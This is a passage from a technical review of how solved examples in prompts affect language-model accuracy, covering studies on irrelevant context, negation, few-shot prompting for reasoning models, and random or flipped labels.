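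Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the failure reflects a deeper problem with reasoning, which examples cannot easily fix. This goes further than their evidence, because they describe the second result for only two models, both small, and never used more than eight examples. The experiment does show that well-chosen examples can fail completely, at least in small models.

### An earlier test in which examples helped

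A year earlier, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) had found in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* that one example could help. They built their test, GSM-IC, by using templates to add one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 fairly easy GSM8K problems. One problem about tickets for fairground rides, for instance, also gives the distance that a neighbour rides to the bus station. The templates produced 58,052 variants, of which they used 4,000. Their main model was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family.

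The prompt contained one solved example, in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more, and the task is to find how many they have together. In the alternative version, the problem also included the fact that Liz has 4 peaches, and the solution left the peaches out. A separate condition added an instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" in the questions.

Shi and colleagues tried this with three styles of solution. In the first, the model reasons step by step. In the second, called least-to-most prompting, it begins by splitting the problem into smaller questions. In the third, it writes a short Python program. The first column below gives accuracy on the original 100 problems, and the others give accuracy after the irrelevant sentences were in place:

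| Style | Original problems | Ordinary example | Ordinary example and instruction | Example with peaches | Peaches and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 78.1% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| Program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% | 62.2% | 63.2% |

In the first two styles, the instruction helped about as much as the example about peaches. This looks like elicitation, since the instruction permits the model to ignore irrelevant information but doesn't explain how to recognise it. But in the program style, the example added 7.8 points and the instruction only 2.3.

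The example recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy in the first two styles and about a quarter in the third. A stricter score counts a problem as solved only if the model gets it right with every irrelevant sentence tried. For step-by-step solutions to the 100 problems, that score was 6% with the ordinary example, 14% with the peaches example and 15% with the instruction.

There was little sign that including the peaches in the prompt hurt performance on other tests. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning went from 60.3% to 59.3% on ordinary GSM8K problems and from 77.6% to 79.1% on another arithmetic test.

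Adding more ordinary examples did not make the model better at ignoring irrelevant facts in longer problems. Shi and colleagues replaced the single ordinary example with four, including some with longer solutions. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.3% to 66.3%. On GSM-IC, whose problems contain irrelevant facts, accuracy on problems that needed more than two steps fell from 70.8% to 69.4%, and from 76.0% to 70.6% when the prompt also contained the instruction. They suggest that the model overfit the examples. Someone who chose a prompt by its GSM8K score would have picked the four-example version despite its lower accuracy on these longer problems.

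### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The example with the peaches raised step-by-step accuracy by 4.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues judged their first condition by whether accuracy stayed within a standard deviation, which was about 4 points for Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, so they could have counted a gain as small as the earlier one as no gain. This doesn't explain the second condition, where neither model improved at all.

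The irrelevant statements also differed in kind. In a question about tickets, a model can discard a neighbour's bicycle ride by checking whether it concerns the things the question asks about. That check would not exclude the statement about five small kiwis, because the question is about kiwis. Shi and colleagues found some evidence that this difference matters. With the ordinary example, step-by-step accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic.

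It isn't clear that examples help less when the irrelevant fact is closer to the topic. Adding the irrelevant sentence about peaches to the example in the prompt raised step-by-step accuracy by 7.1 points on problems with on-topic irrelevant sentences and by 2.0 points on problems with off-topic ones. With least-to-most prompting, the gain was smaller on problems with on-topic sentences, at 2.2 points compared with 4.1.

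A better explanation may be how closely the examples resembled the test questions. All the added sentences in GSM-IC came from a small set of templates, and most gave a fact about another person, as the example about Liz's peaches did. GSM-NoOp contains many kinds of irrelevant detail, and an example in which the size of the fruit doesn't matter may not help a model ignore last year's inflation.

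The errors in the earlier test also seem to have been less systematic. Shi and colleagues had the model solve each problem 20 times and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy with step-by-step prompting from 72.4% to 88.1%, a much larger gain than any example or instruction produced. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of the 20 answers was right, so the model made many of its errors on only some attempts. Subtracting the small kiwis seems more systematic, since two unrelated models made the same mistake, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not try repeated sampling.

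Model size could matter too. Pan and colleagues found that large models learn new mappings from examples much better than small ones do, and code-davinci-002 was probably far larger than Llama 3 8B or Phi-3. Giving one model both kinds of example on both kinds of test would separate these explanations, but neither study did this.

### Irrelevant text and reasoning models

By 2026, the concern had moved from single sentences to the long prompts of AI agents, which contain search results, tool outputs and old conversations. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 benchmarks in *Lost in the Noise*. Before each question, they placed random documents, an unrelated chat, or a text that another model had written to resemble the question without affecting its answer. Most of these additions were longer than 12,000 tokens.

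Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with an unrelated chat and 48.0 with the text that resembled the question. The text that resembled the question lowered scores the most for all seven models. The largest drop was 80.6%, for the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but this figure depends heavily on Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. This model scored 0.8% on one customer-service task. An ordinary average of the same scores falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

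The results on competition mathematics are the closest match to the kiwi problem. With the similar-looking text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 87.7% to 83.2% and gpt-oss-120b's from 93.0% to 90.0%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 76.0% to 41.4%. So some, but not all, reasoning models from 2025 could mostly disregard irrelevant text in mathematics. Gemini's score dropped much further, from 84% to 33%, on questions that require combining facts from several documents, where the irrelevant text looks just like the material the model needs.

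Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, robustness improved with size, but the 14-billion and 32-billion models performed almost the same.

Lee and colleagues then tried several remedies on three of the smaller models. These are the average scores with the similar-looking text in the prompt:

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
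| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for answer and evidence | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Other researchers had designed the prompting method for finding information in long texts. The paper doesn't make clear whether the prompt included solved questions, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of examples.

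Fine-tuning made two of the three models worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models losing abilities they had before. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, worked better. Their own method adds a second reward when another model judges that the model has picked out the useful information in its reasoning. This added about two points in each case. For the largest model, the total improvement over no remedy was still under three points, so training did not remove this failure either.

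### Early tests on negation

Early results on negation were equally discouraging. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, examples made some of the larger models worse at negated questions. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, instead negated the instruction and left the question unchanged. Across nine datasets, they asked models for the correct answer to a question and then for an incorrect one, and did the equivalent for story endings and other tasks.

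They looked mainly at the average of the two scores. Suppose there are two options and a model ignores the change in the instruction. If it gets a share p right when asked for the correct answer, it gets 1 − p right when asked for the incorrect one:

```
average = (p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2
```

The average across the original and negated instructions is then 50%, however good the model is at the underlying task. Jang and colleagues found roughly this result for every size of GPT-3 and of OPT, a series of models from Meta. Larger models did better with the original instruction and correspondingly worse with the negated one.

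Jang and colleagues then added up to eight examples to the prompt. The average stayed near 50% in the comparison they report, although the largest GPT-3 did better on question answering. Three 13-year-olds did the same tasks, and the best method scored 31.3 points below them.

Fine-tuning small OPT models on negated instructions raised their scores on those instructions but lowered their scores on the original ones by a similar amount, so the average remained at about 50%. This is the pattern expected from a model that learns to give the opposite answer regardless of the instruction.

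In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested models from the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on two tasks, putting ten random training examples in the prompt. The models had to judge whether two words are similar or opposite in meaning, and whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The man does not own a mammal" doesn't follow from "The man does not own a dog", because he could own a cat.

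Without examples, these models did about as well as random guessing on the word pairs. Adding examples brought no noticeable improvement on either test, except that a model with 2.7 billion parameters improved on the sentence pairs. The 6-billion-parameter model did not. In earlier work, a fine-tuned model with a few hundred million parameters had reached 92.5% on the word pairs, so the task is not especially hard to learn.

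Truong and colleagues also made the error more common by placing the true statement "An expectorant is a type of medicine" before the unfinished sentence "An expectorant isn't a type of". The models were then much more likely to finish the sentence with a word such as "medicine", apparently because they copied from the line above. An affirmative example can show a model that negation matters, but if it is about the same subject as the question, it may also give the model a wrong answer to copy.

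All of these models are now very old. Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, since ChatGPT had done well on some of the hard cases in a small trial.

### Negated questions in 2026

The failure persisted in some form. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested eight recent models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The negated versions used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For each question a model answered correctly in its ordinary form, they checked whether the model gave the same answer to the negated form.

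| Model | Same answer to the negated question |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. The more confident they were in the original answer, the more often they failed by repeating it.

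These rates probably overstate how often such models misread "not" in normal use. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a model may reasonably treat the question as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues also don't say whether the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, could reason before answering.

The study also did not test examples as a remedy for failures on negation, in the main experiments or in the appendices, so it shows only that the failure persists in recent models without examples. Examples might well help, because Lampinen's argument about nested grammar applies directly here. A few solved questions would show the model that the questioner means the "not" literally.

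### Suppression that is too weak

Yoon and colleagues also looked at how models process the negation, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. For the ordinary question, certain attention heads use the word "Spain" to bring up "Madrid". Adding "not" has three effects:

- These heads pay less attention to "Spain", which weakens "Madrid".
- Other heads give more support to the general category, in this case cities.
- Some neurons, the individual units in the layers between attention layers, favour a particular candidate, such as "Paris".

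The favoured candidate depends mostly on the category and hardly at all on the answer the model has to avoid. For example, answering "Paris" avoids the original answer for Spain but repeats it for France. In 42 of 44 model-benchmark combinations, models repeated the original answer more often when it was also their favoured candidate.

The same process occurs when the model fails, but more weakly. In one important head, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. The difference also appeared among questions that the model got right with one form of negation and wrong with another, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

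To test whether weak suppression causes the failures, the researchers strengthened it in 606 cases where the model had repeated its answer. When they doubled the effect of negation on 256 selected neurons, the model repeated its answer in 58.6% of these cases. When they instead blocked five selected attention heads from drawing information from words like "Spain", the rate was 94.9%. Stronger suppression can therefore change, and perhaps correct, some answers, but most of the failures remained.

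A model might fail on the facts it predicts most confidently because adding "not" doesn't reduce the original answer's lead enough to change the result. Suppose "not" always reduces that lead by 5 points, measured in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). An original answer that led by 3 would then lose by 2, while one that led by 7 would still win by 2. The real mechanism may be more complicated. The researchers tested whether the selected heads gave the original answer more support in the failed cases, and found no such increase in any of four models and clearly lower support in one.

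### Training a stronger correction

The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose, called ALiT, trains the model to make a larger correction when it was more confident to begin with. It builds a target from the model's own logits:

```
target = ordinary + β × (negated − ordinary)
```

Here "ordinary" and "negated" are the logits for the first token of the answer to each form of the question. If β is 1, the target is what the model already does. The method raises β, up to a limit of 20, until another token leads the original answer by as much as the original answer used to lead. In the invented case with a lead of 7, negation moves the gap by 5 and the target must move it by 14, so β is 2.8. With a lead of 3, the target must move the gap by only 6, so β is 1.2. A second part of the training penalises any change in the answers to ordinary questions.

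Gemma 3 12B was trained on 14,951 question pairs from one benchmark, PopQA, and the result was compared with those of three standard training methods. The table gives results on the other five benchmarks. "Right kind" is the share of changed answers that belonged to the right category, and "variety" is the share of answers that were not the most common one in their category.

| Method | Changed its answer | Right kind | Variety |
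|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuning on an alternative answer | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Penalty on the original answer | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

ALiT raised the rate on new PopQA questions from 58.1% to 96.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall, and the average over four general benchmarks fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. ALiT came close to repairing the failure, since the gains extended to questions unlike the training data and did little harm elsewhere.

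Judged on the first column alone, ALiT comes last of the four methods. But preference training and the penalty often produced answers of the wrong kind, and ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to rely on stock answers. On PopQA, a single answer made up about 92% of the fine-tuned model's replies in a typical category. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital is right for every country except France. Fine-tuning therefore masked the failure: when the original answer was also the stock answer, the rate of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 18.8%.

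It is less clear how well ALiT avoids the same problem. The paper gives its rate as 67.1% when the original answer differs from the favoured one and 40.2% when they match, but gives overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6%. These figures can't all be correct for the same test, because an average can't be higher than all of its parts. The training and tests also used the same four forms of negation, so the results don't show whether the model would do any better with words such as "without" or "except".

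## Examples given to models that already reason at length

The largest PaLM often did much better when the one example in its prompt included worked reasoning. Much of that gain probably came from getting the model to reason before it answered, which newer models do without being shown. For these newer models, solved examples often don't improve accuracy in mathematics, and long worked solutions can lower it.

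### When no examples did as well as eight

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, compared chain-of-thought prompts containing solved examples against zero-shot prompts, which only ask the model to reason step by step. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on the 1,319 school problems of GSM8K and 5,000 competition problems from MATH. Every prompt asked the model to box its final answer with a typesetting command.

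The usual scoring program for GSM8K took the last number in a model's text as its answer. Without examples, models tended to box their answers as instructed, and the program scored some of them incorrectly. Under this scoring, examples seemed to help. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to use the boxed answer, the score without examples rose above all the others. This first comparison was uneven because they corrected only the scores without examples, but they corrected all the scores in their later tests.

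They also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx" while still using the old scoring. Accuracy fell when they blanked out the questions and fell further when they also blanked out the solutions, but keeping only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still gave some benefit. When they removed that phrase too, accuracy returned to the level without examples. The phrase contains no mathematics, so it can only have helped with the format.

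With the scoring corrected, the researchers tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, from picking at random to picking the most complex solutions. The models usually did no better with examples than without them, and often did worse. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy on GSM8K occasionally rose by about 0.2 points, or three questions. On the harder MATH problems, nearly every set of examples lowered accuracy.

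Examples clearly helped three weaker models: Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and first-generation Qwen 7B. But Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is newer and much smaller than the two 7B models, did best with no examples. Training therefore seems to matter more than size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more make no difference.

### Did the models ignore the examples?

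Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. Examples with solutions written by stronger models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, generally worked better than ordinary examples but seldom beat using none. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5-72B's performance. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) likewise reports that distracting text in correct examples changed the accuracy of strong recent models by only about 2%.

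One of their own results suggests that examples do have an effect. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same problems. With the examples, the model corrected 92 of its errors and made 91 new ones, so the result changed on 14% of the test. Some of this is probably chance, since any edit to a prompt can change a model's answer. But the examples could also have fixed one kind of error and introduced another, so equal averages don't show that they had no effect.

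### Worked solutions in reasoning models

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion weights, with up to three solved problems in the prompt. For each test question, a search program found the most similar problems among 114,000 with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Two of the five models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the style of these examples should have suited them.

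Adding examples lowered accuracy in every model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and by 4 to 8 with three.

Wang and colleagues found that a model may mistake the test question for the problem in the example and copy steps from it. In one case, the test question requires counting the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example also uses the digits 1 to 8, but its task is to make two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. Its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model copied this step and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each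 add up to 18.

A proper solution takes more steps:

1. A number is divisible by 22 if it is divisible by both 11 and 2.
2. For 11, the sum of the digits in odd positions and the sum of those in even positions must differ by a multiple of 11.
3. The digits add up to 36, an even number, so the difference between the two sums is also even. It can only be 0 or 22.
4. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. Both sums are therefore 18.
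5. For 2, the last digit must be even.

Step 4 shows that the conclusion about the 18s is true, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a misapplied heuristic. The model's mistakes were copying it without deriving it and leaving out step 5. There are 8 ways to choose four digits that add up to 18, and 24 ways to order each group, which gives 8 × 24 × 24 = 4,608 numbers divisible by 11. Only half of them, 2,304, end in an even digit, so leaving out step 5 doubles the count, and checking the copied statement would not reveal the error.

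In other cases, the model failed to use a method from the example that would have helped. One physics example corrects a particle's lifetime for time dilation before calculating how far the particle travels. The test question needed the same correction, but the model left it out. Such cases are weaker evidence that the examples did harm, because the model might have made the same mistake without them.

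### Similarity or length?

The length of the example solutions could explain part of the drop with three examples, though hardly the drop with one. For AIME, each example's reasoning and answer averaged about 6,900 tokens, and Wang and colleagues limited the context to about 32,000. Three average examples would take up nearly 21,000 tokens, leaving only about 11,000 for the question and the model's own reasoning.

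In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, replacing random examples with retrieved ones, which had much longer solutions, cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5% in some settings. Using fewer retrieved examples to match the total length of the random ones brought accuracy back to about 68%, so the extra length seems to have caused the drop in that test.

The length of the examples may also explain why Chung and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly improved when given up to 128 worked solutions. A set of 128 solutions as long as the AIME examples would fill almost 900,000 tokens, so theirs were presumably much shorter.

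### Turning a solution into advice

Examples can influence both the reasoning a model writes and the answer it draws from that reasoning:

```
P(reasoning, answer | question, examples)
  = P(reasoning | question, examples)
    × P(answer | question, reasoning, examples)
```

Wang and colleagues first removed the example from the step in which the model gives its answer. The model wrote its reasoning with the example in the prompt, then answered from a new prompt that contained only the question and that reasoning. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary one-shot prompting but lower than with no examples, which suggests that the example had made the reasoning itself worse.

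Their full remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), has three steps. The model compares the example question with the new one, extracts ideas that should transfer from the example's solution, and then solves the new question without seeing that solution. In a longer version, I2S+, the model also criticises and revises its reasoning up to three times. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025. In the voting columns, the model solves each problem 3 or 32 times without examples, and its most common answer counts as its final answer.

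| Model | No examples | I2S | I2S+ | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 51.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 39.3% | 44.7% |

The paper's introduction gives the 7B model's gain with I2S+ as 12 points, but the gain calculated from these scores is 9.3. On GPQA, I2S alone added between 0.1 and 2.0 points, and I2S+ added between 3.4 and 3.9. I2S also improved the AIME scores of two commercial models, raising GPT-4.1 from 34% to 48% and o1-mini, which already reasoned at length, by 2.7 points.

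It isn't clear how much of this comes from the examples. I2S uses more computation than a single attempt, and voting over 32 attempts without examples beat I2S+ on AIME for all three models. With self-revision and no examples, the 14B model scored 56.7%, above its I2S score. Running the same three steps with an unrelated example would show whether the solution contributes anything. The AIME test is also small, with each problem worth 3.3 points.

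*GRAD* (Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the idea that examples can transfer a method without their subject matter. The study trained a model to write short examples for each question. One question is about a $40 sandwich and another that costs "thrice as much". Given retrieved problems about restaurant bills, the answering model priced the second sandwich at a third of the first and gave a total of $53.33. Given the trained model's examples, which were about coffee and notebooks and used the phrase "three times that amount", it correctly answered $160. However, the study capped answers at 256 tokens, far too few for long reasoning.

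### Base models and models told not to reason

A base model can gain more from a worked solution than a model that already reasons at length, because the example shows it both to reason and for how long. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a base model with 80 billion weights, tested this on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Longer reasoning in the examples generally raised the scores of several base models, though the effect varied between models.

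On harder problems, the examples could restrict how long a model reasoned. Yandex therefore used no examples for competition mathematics and programming, and let each model decide how much to write. It ran LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that require finding an algorithm, both ways:

| Base model | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
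| Nemotron-3-Super | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1% | close to 0% |

The comparison between the two columns is imperfect because the models always chose the most likely token in the runs with an example and sampled at random in the runs without one. Even so, DeepSeek's base model fell from 38% with an example to almost nothing without one, which suggests that it needed the example to attempt the task properly. AliceAI, a base model that had already learned to reason at length, did better without the example. Its training had ended with 280 billion tokens of material meant to develop reasoning and tool use.

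Current commercial models can gain from examples when they have little chance to reason. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on tracking positions in a graph whose points were named after fruit. The researchers turned reasoning off, or to low for Gemini, and capped answers at 16 tokens. The stronger models improved substantially with up to 32 examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80%. Results were clearly different in a control with a shuffled path through the graph, so the models were not just ruling out unlikely answers. The experiment does not show whether the examples would still help if the models could reason freely.

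### What the developers advise

Developers' guides differ on whether to start with examples. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the desired output is complicated. It warns that examples that don't closely match the instructions may produce poor results. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* has sample instructions for the company's newest models but no advice on solved examples. The more general *Prompt engineering* guide still has a section on them.

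Google's *Prompt design strategies*, which covers Gemini 3, recommends always including examples but warns that too many can make a model overfit to them. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* says that several examples can make reasoning models more accurate. But the examples it gives are trivia questions with one-line answers, which mainly show the model how short its answer should be.

Anthropic once told users that more examples meant better performance, especially on complex tasks. Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, is more restrained and presents examples chiefly as a way to control format, tone and structure. It recommends varying them enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. It also says that worked examples can guide a model's reasoning, and suggests giving the problem, the method and the expected answer. This is close to I2S, which includes the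 method but leaves out the long solution.

None of these guides gives measurements to support its advice on examples. The advice to use examples for format fits the findings of Cheng and colleagues well. The claims that examples improve reasoning are harder to assess, and anyone relying on these claims should test their own task with and without examples.

### Why examples may bring no gain

If examples don't raise a model's score, the failure may already be gone, the model may have nothing left to learn from them, or they may be displacing better reasoning. A test with scrambled examples can help to distinguish these cases. The table shows the accuracy to expect on the class of inputs that originally failed:

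| Explanation | No examples | Solved examples | Scrambled examples of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure is already gone | High | High | High |
| The model has nothing left to learn from the examples | Low | Low | Low |
| The examples displace better reasoning | Higher | Lower | Higher, unless length is the cause |

A model may have the ability and still score low in all three columns if the examples fit its wrong rule as well as the correct one. The ordinary problems shown to o1-preview before the kiwi question probably fit both.

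If examples lower the score, it also helps to record the length of the model's reasoning. Shorter reasoning with examples suggests that the model is imitating their length, as Yandex found on hard problems. If the reasoning stays long but repeats steps from the example, the cause is more likely copying, and a short description of the method may work better than the full solution.

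## Experiments with wrong, flipped or reworded examples

Scrambled examples can show whether a model uses its examples at all. Researchers change one part of the examples at a time, usually the answers, to find out what the model takes from them. If accuracy rises as much with wrong answers as with right ones, the examples have elicited a rule that the model already had.

### Random answers

The best-known experiment of this kind, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the answer in every example with one drawn at random from the permitted answers lowered scores by no more than 5 points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

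When the answers in the examples were all wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, still kept 97% of the gain it got from correct examples on multiple-choice questions. On classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Examples with only texts or only labels helped about as little as giving no examples. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly show what the texts look like, which answers are possible and how the two are formatted, while the model learned the rule in training. This is task recognition, and they warn that examples may not work on a task whose rule the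 model has not already learned.

Random answers are a mild test, however, because about half of them are right in a task with two labels. In the simple Bayesian formula, a wrong answer cancels a right one, so the model keeps whichever rule it favoured at the start. That rule was correct in most of these tasks, but in a systematic failure it is wrong, and random answers would leave it in place.

### Where the answers matter

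*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets and looked at each one separately. It fitted a straight line to the results:

```
accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × share of correct labels in the examples
```

The slope β₁ averaged 0.309, so changing every label from right to wrong would lower accuracy by about 31 points on average. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J scored up to 80 points higher with right labels than with wrong ones. Averaging over many datasets hides such cases. Min and colleagues themselves mention a drop of nearly 14 points on a set of financial news.

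Some of the datasets with flat lines are weak evidence about the effect of labels, because the models could hardly do the task at all, and wrong examples can't do much harm to a model that is already guessing. Some of the steep lines are also suspect. Most texts in a hate speech dataset may have the same label, so reversing the labels changes which one is more common in the prompt, and majority-label bias could then produce the slope. But with balanced examples, the average slope on the imbalanced datasets was still 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for the other, so imbalance doesn't explain the whole effect.

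Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured both a model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right label. If that probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60 on a question with two options, the model still picks the right answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. They tested Llama and Falcon models with every number of examples that fitted in the prompt. When a model did better than guessing after seeing examples with correct labels, random labels almost always made its predictions worse.

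They give four reasons why the earlier study found so little:

- It did not look at probabilities.
- It used 16 examples in most tests, and the harm from random labels grows with the number.
- Only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more.
- On some tasks its models may have been close to guessing.

They also tested a rule that no model could have encountered in training. Two of the researchers had exchanged private messages, and the models had to identify who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than chance, and accuracy rose with the number of examples. So models can learn a new rule from the answers in a prompt, at least an easy one with two labels, and the random-label result doesn't prove otherwise.

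### Flipped labels

Random labels remove information, while flipped labels give the model consistent evidence against what it learned in training. Here is a prompt with three reversed examples:

```
Review: A warm and funny film.
Sentiment: negative
Review: The plot makes no sense.
Sentiment: positive
Review: I would happily watch it again.
Sentiment: negative
Review: A dull and lifeless sequel.
Sentiment:
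```

A model will answer "positive" if it follows the examples and "negative" if it follows its habit. When there are only two labels and answers are scored against the true labels, accuracy below 50% means that the model mostly follows the examples. A model that is right 80% of the time with ordinary examples would score 20% if it reversed every answer.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested flipped labels in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), using 16 examples per label, 32 in all. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it gave the flipped label 77.5% of the time. The accuracy of small models changed much less and often stayed above chance. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same trend in other models with 16 examples.

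Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override a habit. But they count all the GPT-3 models as small, including the one with 175 billion weights, because none of them went clearly below chance. This makes the conclusion partly true by definition. The 175-billion-weight model must differ from text-davinci-002 in something besides size, perhaps the training data or later training.

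Small models don't ignore flipped labels either. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, about halfway between ignoring the flipped labels and always following them. When it sorted news articles into four topics, 43.9% of its answers were right and 20.8% matched the flipped labels. The remaining third matched neither, which looks more like confusion than a choice between two rules.

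The paper's main claim, that small models can't reverse their labels, is based on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. The two labels always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed every flipped example. The real evidence is the models' accuracy, which was still falling as the number of examples rose to eight.

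### Certainty, and much longer prompts

Kossen and colleagues found that large models could follow flipped labels clearly more often than chance. However, the models' confidence in those answers remained lower than with ordinary labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. An instruction explaining that the labels were reversed helped when the prompt contained few examples but made no difference when it contained many. Arbitrary labels such as A and B were easier to learn than flipped ones and harder than ordinary ones, as one would expect if the model has no prior preference among them.

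| Study | Weights | Flipped examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna Kumar | 1 to 12 billion | 1 to 8 | Llama 3.1 8B follows about half the time on film reviews |
| Wei and colleagues | Up to 540 billion | 32 | text-davinci-002 follows 77.5% of the time, small models much less |
| Kossen and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | As many as fit | Large models beat chance but stay less certain |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of "override". Wei and colleagues count a model as overriding its habit if it gives the flipped answer more often than not. Kossen and colleagues require it to become as certain as it is with ordinary labels. A model could easily meet the first standard without meeting the second.

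The number of examples also matters. If a model follows the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, a study that stops at eight examples may test it in the middle of its change. With a discount of 0.5 in their formula, quadrupling the examples from eight to 32 only doubles the evidence.

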